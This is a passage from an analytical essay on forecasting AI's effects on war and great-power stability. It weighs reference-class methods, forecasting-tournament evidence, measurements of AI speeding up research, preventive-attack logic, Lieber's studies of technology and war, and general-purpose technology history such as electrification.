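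In Green and Armstrong's remedy, structured analogies, an administrator describes the conflict, lists its possible outcomes and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles the conflict and differs from it, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches it to one of the possible outcomes. The administrator then takes the outcome of the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast. One expert, for example, compared a hostile bid for a telephone company to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The forecast was therefore that the bid would end as the bank takeover had.

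They tested the method on eight real conflicts, disguising them where necessary and discarding answers from experts who recognised them. The figures in brackets are numbers of forecasts.

| Conflict | Correct by chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
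| Sports players demanding 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee contesting a downgraded job | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Manufacturer deciding how many plants to build | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Two states in dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
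| Average of the eight conflicts | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Unaided experts did barely better than chance, and experts who used the method were more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts. But Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two groups at random. They also moved 44 forecasts into the unaided group because the experts who made them had been asked to use the method but could not think of any analogy. Those forecasts were right 34 per cent of the time. Counting them as attempts to use the method would lower its accuracy from 46 to roughly 42 per cent, which is still a clear improvement.

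Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one did best, and were right 60 per cent of the time. But they made only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so their true rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Membership of this group also depended on what experts could remember, and those who qualified might have forecast these conflicts well by any method. However, general expertise does not seem to explain their success, because experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

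Accuracy was 49 per cent when an expert's closest analogy came from their own experience or that of someone close to them, and 37 per cent when it came from books, news reports or other second-hand accounts. The lower figure is more relevant to historical precedents, because anyone forecasting AI from the history of electricity or the July crisis of 1914 has to rely on second-hand accounts.

The study gives only partial support to counting many cases. Experts who thought of two or more analogies were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who thought of one. But when Green and Armstrong pooled all the analogies instead of using each expert's closest one, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 per cent. Looking for several cases seems to help, perhaps because experts are then more likely to find a close match, but giving all the cases equal weight does not. The study covered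 only eight conflicts, so neither difference is firmly established.

Role-playing was a better guide than past cases. In Green (2003), *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, students who acted out the parties' roles produced the right outcome 62 per cent of the time, while game theorists were right about a third of the time.

### The Good Judgment Project

Better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the American intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to training in probability. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging, statistical models and common biases. Each year the volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such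 as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

The researchers used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In the tournament's version, zero is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. An hour of training improved the average score by between 6 and 12 per cent, depending on the year, which is a useful but modest gain. In the first year the score fell from 0.42 to 0.38. A forecaster who is always 70 per cent confident, and right 70 per cent of the time, scores 0.42. Raising both figures to just under 75 per cent would bring the score down to 0.38.

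The evidence that comparison classes produced the gain is weaker. In the first year, some volunteers took a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. They improved by 11 per cent, about as much as those who learned to use base rates.

In the fourth year, trained volunteers could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores, but volunteers ticked that box for only 580 of their 6,714 explanations. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, wonders whether questions with an obvious comparison class are easier. Chang and colleagues compared each score with others on the same question, which should remove much of that effect. But better forecasters may be more likely to look for a comparison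 class.

According to Kokotajlo, the tournament's questions also generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 per cent. Volunteers saw their scores and rankings as each question closed. Members of the project argue in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* that forecasters need a fairly stable environment and practice to develop skill. Someone who forecasts the military balance of 2050 will get no score for more than twenty years.

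### "Reference class tennis"

People who agree to start with a reference class can still choose different ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes three answers to the question of what happens once AI can improve itself.

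One commenter grouped the prediction that AI will transform the world with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly been wrong every time, and concluded that nothing would happen. The economist Robin Hanson compared the change to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had begun a faster kind of growth. Extrapolating from these, he expected the economy to double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, it would be the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which the old rules no longer applied. Each class led to the forecast that its user already favoured.

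In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky had already complained that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be. His test is whether the new case is like another ball from the same barrel. A student's next essay passes because it differs from the earlier essays no more than they differ from one another. AI fails when the class is electricity, railways and the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes, even if the resulting predictions are vague.

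Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion by choosing a class, and had spent a long time answering Yudkowsky's other arguments. He thinks the two approaches differ only in degree, because reasoning about causes also relies on general concepts, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and people should ask how well those concepts have worked in earlier forecasts. His reply is fair, since the threshold in the nuclear comparison, for example, depends on a causal theory of how AI research will speed up, and that theory has no long record either.

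In 2019 Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally, but two years later he proposed that people stop using the term. It had originally meant reference class forecasting, but he was hearing people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias or dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. These other methods were gaining credibility from experiments on reference classes that had not tested them. He still favours reference classes and wants people to name the method they are using.

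His advice is useful for forecasts about AI and war. Someone who says "on the outside view, AI will spread slowly" may be relying on a count of past technologies, an analogy with electricity or a feeling that rapid change is unlikely. If listeners know which one it is, they can ask for the list of cases, question the comparison or disregard the feeling.

The tournament provides some evidence that comparison classes are useful even though people can choose whichever class suits them. A forecaster estimating the chance of a Russian missile test could count tests over five years or thirty, or only in years of tension, and no rule settled which was right. Trained forecasters still did better than untrained ones, and those who said they used comparison classes did particularly well.

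But the freedom to choose a class probably did less harm in the tournament than it would in a debate about AI, because a forecaster who chose a convenient class soon received a bad score. The reasonable classes for a missile test may also have given fairly similar rates, whereas those in Yudkowsky's example give forecasts ranging from nothing happening to an economy that doubles every fortnight.

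Even in AI, some reference classes are large enough to help check a forecast. Around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec thought machines had recently reached the intelligence of insects, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom later dated the same milestone to the 1970s. Anyone who bases a forecast on a similar comparison today can at least count how often experts have made such comparisons before.

### From one year to several decades

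Very few studies have checked political forecasts over decades. Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting found that many old forecasts are too imprecise to score, or depend on information that nobody can now obtain. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies that have checked them. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change.

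On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than non-specialists across all these horizons combined. Their average error was 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists, on a Brier scale from zero to one. They also beat a formula that gave every country the base rate, even though the formula used the true rates for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, though both groups beat the base rate. Errors grew with the forecast horizon on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

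This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right. The specialists' main advantage was telling likely candidates from unlikely ones, such as Pakistan from Sweden. That skill could help forecast which states will gain from AI. It is less useful for forecasting whether AI will make war more likely, because there is only one candidate to assess.

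The base rate varied eightfold depending on the choice of class. Across the countries that looked like plausible candidates, 12 per cent of the 25-year questions ended with a new declared nuclear power. But only three states became declared nuclear powers in the whole period, which is about 1.5 per cent of the world's roughly 200 states.

The case for staying close to a base rate gets stronger as the forecast horizon lengthens, provided that the underlying process is stable. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that when current information is of little use in predicting a distant outcome, even the best possible forecast barely improves on the long-run frequency. In many regular processes, the predictive value of current information approaches zero as the horizon lengthens.

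In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year amounts to a 63 per cent chance over a century. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, and people ask about AI because they think it might change that chance.

Long time horizons may also distort people's forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are influenced by when they expect a question to close, and argues that this should lead to overestimates of risk in fields including geopolitics. A likely reason is that a question such as "will this happen by 2050?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so someone who wants points soon has a reason to give a higher probability. The effect should be larger for more distant questions, but most of the site's long-term questions are still open, so nobody can check this yet.

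This evidence applies best to the part of a forecast that does not depend on AI. Great-power wars, crises and arms agreements have all happened often enough that a forecaster can use their frequencies to estimate what would happen without AI. The evidence applies much less to how soon AI will change military strength, or how much it will change those frequencies, because nobody in these experiments had to forecast the effects of a new technology over decades.

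Kahneman and Tversky's correction suggests keeping the adjustment for AI small. In an invented example, the historical frequency of some kind of war implies a 10 per cent chance of one over the next 25 years, and a persuasive argument about AI implies 30 per cent. If such arguments have a reliability of 0.2, the corrected forecast is 10 + 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 14 per cent. At 0.6, it is 22 per cent. Tetlock found in his earlier research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead, which favours the 14 per cent forecast.

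A forecaster who follows this cautious procedure will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything in the record. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that drawback because people who try to predict exceptional outcomes also raise many false alarms. A publisher can reasonably accept missing an occasional best-seller to avoid many bad bets. A government may prefer some false alarms to missing the one technology that breaks with the past, but it can prepare for that possibility without treating it as likely.

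## Two reasons to reject comparison with past technologies

Some people argue that no earlier technology resembles AI closely enough to forecast its effects, because AI, unlike railways or power stations, can do the research that produces the next technology. Others reject technological precedents altogether because they think states go to war over security, territory and power, and that technology mostly affects how they fight. The first group expects AI to change world politics more than any precedent implies, while the second expects it to change much less.

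### A century of military science in ten years

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, illustrates the research argument with submarines. If AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a hundred years of progress at the old rate, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deploys, detection research would be fifty years ahead of the level once expected at the end of that submarine's working life. Governments have no experience of "a century of military science occurring every decade", and a state that relied on hidden submarines to deter attack could lose that protection within one procurement cycle.

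Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and decline to predict dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), where he expects superintelligence to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign.

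A tenfold speed-up is a demanding assumption, because research requires physical work as well as thinking. Suppose a new undersea sensor takes ten years to develop, with seven spent on theory, design and analysis and three on building prototypes and testing them at sea. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and doesn't change the second, the project takes 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 years, which is 2.7 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, three years would remain, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to shorten the building and testing too, perhaps through better simulation or automated laboratories. Codebreaking and cyberattack need few physical experiments, so AI could greatly speed up research in those fields long before it did the same for submarine technology.

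Experts disagree sharply about how AI will affect science in general. Pruet and colleagues quote the chief executive of Microsoft, whose goal is to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who suggest that AI could slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

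The evidence on AI research itself is better. The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

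The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that basis, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

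Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it requires nine times the labour. Because the required speed-up in methods is uncertain, she gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a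 speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra's main inference is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her own reasoning, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress in a field where researchers can run experiments on a computer and score them automatically. A field where researchers have to wait for ships and sea trials should gain less from the same AI.

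OpenAI's figures also vary by task. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the tasks that required complex code for running models. In an earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026), OpenAI warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind such measures.

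The acceleration has still surprised people who study it closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anyone who assumed AI would keep improving at its old rate was probably wrong within twelve months, which is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will follow the same timetable as electricity.

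### The Industrial Revolution with a faster clock

People who say that AI has no precedent still compare it with past events. Kokotajlo asked forecasters to stop using the phrase "outside view", and some years later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario which predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over a decade than the Industrial Revolution. Pruet and colleagues think the closest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War, which is a poor precedent for a conflict between great powers because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

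A forecast based on the Industrial Revolution predicts slow change if it assumes the same pace. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship of the East India Company, was destroying Chinese war junks in 1841, 72 years later. If AI doubles the pace of change, the same interval lasts 36 years, and if it multiplies the pace by ten, about seven. The size of this speedup has to come from a theory of how AI will affect research, not from the historical record. Forecasters who expect a transformed military balance in the 2030s disagree with those who expect it in the 2060s mostly about how large the speedup will be.

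So the no-precedent argument still uses a reference class, which is an old case assumed to happen faster. That assumption can be legitimate, because METR has evidence that research in at least one field has become faster. But it only helps forecast timing. Europe went from 1815 to 1914 without a general war while industry spread across the continent, and compressing that century into ten years does not tell us whether the peace would have held.

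### Four technologies that were supposed to cause war or prevent it

The political scientist Keir Lieber doubts that technology has much effect on whether states fight. His book *War and the Engineers* (2005) tests offence–defence theory, the idea that war is more likely when technology makes attacking easier than defending, or when leaders believe that it does. Its proponents usually assume that technologies that improve mobility favour attackers and those that improve firepower favour defenders. Lieber asks whether each technology shifted the advantage as predicted, and whether leaders' beliefs about that advantage led them to war.

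| Technology | What the theory predicts | What Lieber finds |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Attack becomes easier and war more likely | Railways helped defenders more, because an invader left its own network behind at the frontier. Prussia's leaders did not choose war because they thought trains favoured the attacker. |
| Rifled small arms and artillery | Defence becomes easier and war less likely | Firepower did help defenders, but Germany's leaders went to war in 1914 with a fair idea of what it would cost. |
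| Tanks | Attack becomes easier and war more likely | Hitler's plans for conquest did not depend on confidence in tanks, and skilful use explains the victories of 1940 better than the machines do. |
| Nuclear weapons | Conquest becomes almost impossible and rivalry eases | The United States and the Soviet Union went on competing for military superiority. |

He concludes that states decide what they want and then use whatever technology they have to get it. This fits the view of historians who think that leaders, rather than railway timetables, caused the First World War.

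Four cases are few, but they are among those where supporters of the theory would most expect it to work, so its failure there is stronger evidence than failure in four obscure cases would be. The nuclear case is less convincing than the other three. Lieber is right that the rivalry continued, but the superpowers never fought each other, and many people would count that as the theory's main prediction coming true.

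His test also covers only one way technology can lead to war. A technology that favours neither attack nor defence can still make one state much stronger than another. The railways Russia planned before 1914 alarmed German leaders for this reason, even if railways in general favoured defenders.

Offence–defence theory gives no clear prediction for AI anyway. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 report by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, divides the military question into separate contests, such as hiding versus finding and cyberattack versus cyberdefence. AI could help the attacker in one and the defender in another, so a single verdict on whether it favours attack would mean little.

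In *Emerging Technologies and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War* (2019), Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge look at past alarms about new weapons and argue that very few technologies have fundamentally changed international conflict. People expected poison gas to transform warfare, but armies learned to protect themselves and found that high explosives did more damage. Technologies that did prove important, such as the aeroplane and the tank, took decades to have their effect.

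This is good advice against panic, but it relies on a reference class of technologies that people once thought would change everything. Sechser and colleagues do not count the technologies in that class. If one alarm in twenty was right, the base rate would be 5 per cent, which is low but too high for a defence ministry to ignore. The class includes the atomic bomb, and the people who raised the alarm about it were right.

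### Preventive attack

Burdette and three RAND colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't". They start from the general causes of war and argue that AI would have to act through them, for example by changing the balance of power or distorting leaders' judgement. In most cases, it would lead to war only if political conditions were already dangerous.

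RAND researchers have most closely studied the route of preventive attack, in which a state starts a war now because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, would tempt a government to do this. That depends mainly on how large a shift in power its leaders expect, whether they think an attack would stop it, and how damaging the war would be. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), finds that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also think that the changes will come fast and the first state to benefit will stay ahead.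 Leaders who are unsure of these things are generally reluctant to start a war.

Whether a government attacks a rival can depend on how confident it is in its forecasts about AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the government would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival gained a decisive lead through AI, and 30 from a war. Attacking makes sense only if AI will bring a decisive lead, the rival will get there first, there will be no chance to catch up afterwards, and the attack will succeed. If the government gives each of these an independent chance of 50 per cent, an attack prevents 100 × 0.5⁴, or about 6, units of harm on average. That is less than the harm from war, so the government stays at peace. If it gives each a 90 per cent chance, an attack prevents about 66 units and looks worthwhile.

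Pruet and colleagues describe the same logic with two states, one permanently behind the other. The weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits come gradually, but it has a much stronger reason to strike first if they come suddenly and are decisive.

Strong states have so far held back from preventive attacks on major rivals. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s and China's in 1963 and 1964, but no president ordered an attack. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Data centres are easier to hit than submarines or buried laboratories, and Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but during a conflict that had already begun. A government considering a preventive attack on AI would also struggle to choose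 the moment because, as RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out, there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one.

Belief in AI's power could cause a war whether or not the belief is true. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that, given existing political and military realities, smarter and faster decisions would change less than people expect, and that preventive war is therefore unlikely "to the extent that policymakers share these conclusions". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter Import AI that people who persuade governments to take powerful AI seriously may therefore make an attack more likely.

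### How each side answers the other

Someone who thinks AI has no precedent can reply to Lieber that all four of his technologies left time for politics to adjust. Prussia spent decades learning to use railways, and its neighbours could watch. If a rival's military science advanced by a century in ten years, governments would have to react to weapons they had never planned for, and even a government with peaceful aims might decide that waiting was too dangerous. This objection is powerful because Burdette and Demelash accept that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war. Political scientists who expect AI to matter little are assuming that the shift will be small or slow.

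The best reply from the political side is that research still has to be turned into power. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military impact of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compares an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Even a much better weapon could face delays like those Ding and Dafoe found for electricity, and a leader would have to be willing to use it against an enemy that may have nuclear missiles. METR did not study how armed forces absorb AI or whether leaders would use such a weapon.

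On present evidence, the political side has the stronger case about what AI has done so far, but the 2026 measurements make it risky to assume that this will last. They cover software tasks at a few companies, so they are weak evidence about submarines or missile defence. But they show that the pace of a technology can change within a year, which happens in none of Lieber's cases. Measuring whether AI is shortening the time that armed forces take to develop and field a new weapon would greatly narrow the disagreement.

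### Answers to the five questions

1. Without a precedent, military strength changes within a few years of the point at which AI does most research, and soonest in fields such as cyberattack that need little physical testing. Nobody can date that point from history. Pruet and colleagues observe that the argument about much more capable AI has narrowed to a gap between two years and ten, and that both are short for a defence ministry. Those who put politics first expect decades, as with aeroplanes and tanks, and expect the pace to depend on what governments choose to fund.

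2. If AI does the research, gaps widen quickly in favour of whoever has the most computing power. If the important thresholds require far more of it than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China can reach them; if they turn out to be cheap, small groups could acquire dangerous weapons. The political view gives no general answer, because wealth, alliances and aims decide which states turn a technology into strength.

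3. The no-precedent view implies a higher chance of great-power war, above all if progress is abrupt and one state is clearly behind. The political view keeps the forecast close to the historical frequency. Burdette and Demelash would raise it if leaders became convinced that AI would soon give a rival a lasting and decisive advantage, so a forecaster should watch what governments believe as well as what AI can do.

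4. Crises become harder to stop if new weapons appear faster than officials can learn what they do. AI might also uncover secrets that states rely on for their safety, while discoveries made inside a rival's data centre stay hidden. Those who put politics first think that leaders who want to avoid war will find ways to slow down. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that AI's effect on stability may change as armed forces gain experience with it, so the early years could be a poor guide to the later ones.

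5. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control badly suited to AGI and suggest new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. If AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, a treaty may be out of date before it takes effect. On the political view, agreement depends on whether the rivals want one, and technical obstacles come second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would not rely on either forecast. They want the United States to make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or to restrict it.

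## Do general-purpose technologies form a class that predicts anything?

The forecast that AI will take decades to change armed forces comes from economic research on general-purpose technologies, of which electricity is the best studied. Ding and Dafoe based their expectation of a long delay on this research. General-purpose technologies could supply the base rate that a single precedent can't, but only if economists agreed on which inventions belong to the class and many of those inventions had followed the same course as electricity.

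### Why invention comes too slowly

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) gives the standard definition of a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that has a lot of room for improvement, and that makes research in those industries more productive. They call the last feature "innovational complementarities". An electric motor, for example, saves some fuel, but it also lets engineers design tools and factories that would not have worked with a steam engine.

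Their model has one industry that improves the core technology and many others that invent uses for it. Suppose a better computer chip would cost its maker 10 to develop and would be worth 16, half to the maker through higher sales and half to the companies that build products with it. The maker would lose 2, so it would not develop the chip, although everyone together would gain 6. A company that could design a new product around the chip has the same problem, because part of the benefit would go to the chipmaker and part to other users, who get better chips as the market grows. Each invention that isn't made also makes the others less worthwhile.

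A large early customer can break the deadlock. The American armed forces and space programme bought most of the first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, when they were too expensive for almost anyone else. The model implies that without such a customer both kinds of invention will come more slowly than they should, but it gives no estimate of the delay in years.

### The dynamo and the factory

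The number usually comes from Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David, an economic historian, wanted to explain why American companies had bought so many computers with so little visible effect on productivity. He pointed out that electricity had once been equally disappointing. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

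In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved little, because the shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were working. Later they used several motors, each driving a group of machines through a shorter shaft. The large gains came only when engineers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

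Unit drive removed the need for the shafts and for the heavy walls and ceilings that supported them. Under the old system, the machines that used the most power had to stand near the main shaft. Now managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and alter one department without stopping the others. But this required a new building, and few owners would scrap a factory that still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also stress the price of electricity, which fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17.

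The results appeared in the 1920s, about four decades after Edison's first stations. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some thirty years, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions. Factories also needed less capital for each unit of output, as the account of unit drive implies, and capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most.

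A change in the labour market was another common cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more in real terms than ten years earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. David and Wright think the surge was so large because this change coincided with electrification. If so, electricity alone might have produced a smaller or later surge.

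David and Wright found a similar but weaker pattern in Britain, where manufacturing productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War and 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. A country that adopts a technology late can copy a mature version of it, which shortens the delay.

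*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) makes the broadest comparison, using figures on electricity in manufacturing for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Its results are less favourable to the theory. It found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread, and the gains varied widely between economies. The American gains of the 1920s therefore show what electrification could do in favourable conditions, and a forecaster should not expect every country that adopts such a technology to match them.

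### Economists disagree about the members

In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), the economic historian Alexander Field surveyed published lists of general-purpose technologies and found that they differed. For the period since the Industrial Revolution, some economists accept only steam, electricity and information technology. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 across human history, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. David and Wright had already seen an earlier version of that list and worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

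The disagreement affects the military argument. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft and cite Field's survey as finding them on none of the lists. But *Economic Transformations* includes the aeroplane among its 24 general-purpose technologies. The aeroplane first flew in 1903 and was used in combat over France in 1914, so a class that includes it contains at least one technology that was quickly put to military use.

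Field also doubted that the class picks out the technologies with large effects, noting that the cotton gin had one purpose and large effects, while the felt-tip pen has many purposes and trivial effects. He questioned whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to be worth grouping. He also thought economists had misread the history. In his view, it was the steam turbine that made commercial electric power possible, and dynamos had already been under development for decades.

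Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answer him with a revised definition. A general-purpose technology, in their account:

- develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies;
- makes many further inventions possible;
- typically contributes to economic, political and social change;
- has no close substitutes;
- has many uses, or one use that most of the economy needs;
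- starts out crude and improves over a long period.

The felt-tip pen does not count as a general-purpose technology because a pencil can usually replace it. The cotton gin's large effects don't contradict their account, since they never claimed that only general-purpose technologies have large effects. They accept that the boundary of the class is fuzzy, but economists find it useful to distinguish industries with a few competitors from industries with many, and that boundary is fuzzy too. As for the dynamo, they reply that the technology is the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing electric current, not any single machine. That knowledge grew over centuries.

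This is a good answer to Field, but it makes the class harder to forecast with. If a technology is a growing body of knowledge, it has no clear start date from which to measure a delay. Bekar and colleagues also leave productivity out of the definition so that economists can investigate whether such technologies raise it. Even if AI has all six features, then, a forecaster could not infer from them when, or whether, productivity will rise.

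Bekar and colleagues also argue that researchers can prove that something is a general-purpose technology but can rarely prove that it isn't, because later research may find features that earlier work missed. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to try to show that electricity wasn't one. They found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues object that the inventors of the washing machine and the computer had no reason to cite a patent for electricity, although both machines need it. They are right about the patents, but if almost nothing can be ruled out of the class, a forecaster learns little from knowing that AI belongs to it.

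### Railways and the average delay

Whether railways count as a general-purpose technology depends on the wording of the definition. Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions, one requiring "many uses" and the other requiring only that a technology be "widely used". Railways have one use, transport, so they meet only the second definition, which Bekar and colleagues prefer. Under that definition, railways and electricity belong to the same class, so comparing AI to railways is no longer an alternative to comparing it to electricity.

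Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) has one of the shortest published lists. It concentrates on electricity and information technology, which it describes as perhaps the two most important so far. The list in *Economic Transformations* includes both, along with steam and railways. The table gives the rough delay between an early practical version of each of these four technologies and its broad economic effect.

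| Technology | Start | Broad effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Watt's patent, 1769 | High-pressure engines spread, about 1850 | 81 years |
| Railways | First steam passenger line between two cities, 1830 | About 6,000 miles of line in Britain, 1850 | 20 years |
| Electricity | Practical dynamo, 1871 | Surge in American factories, from 1919 | 48 years |
| Computers | First electronic computers, 1945 | American productivity growth speeds up, 1995 | 50 years |

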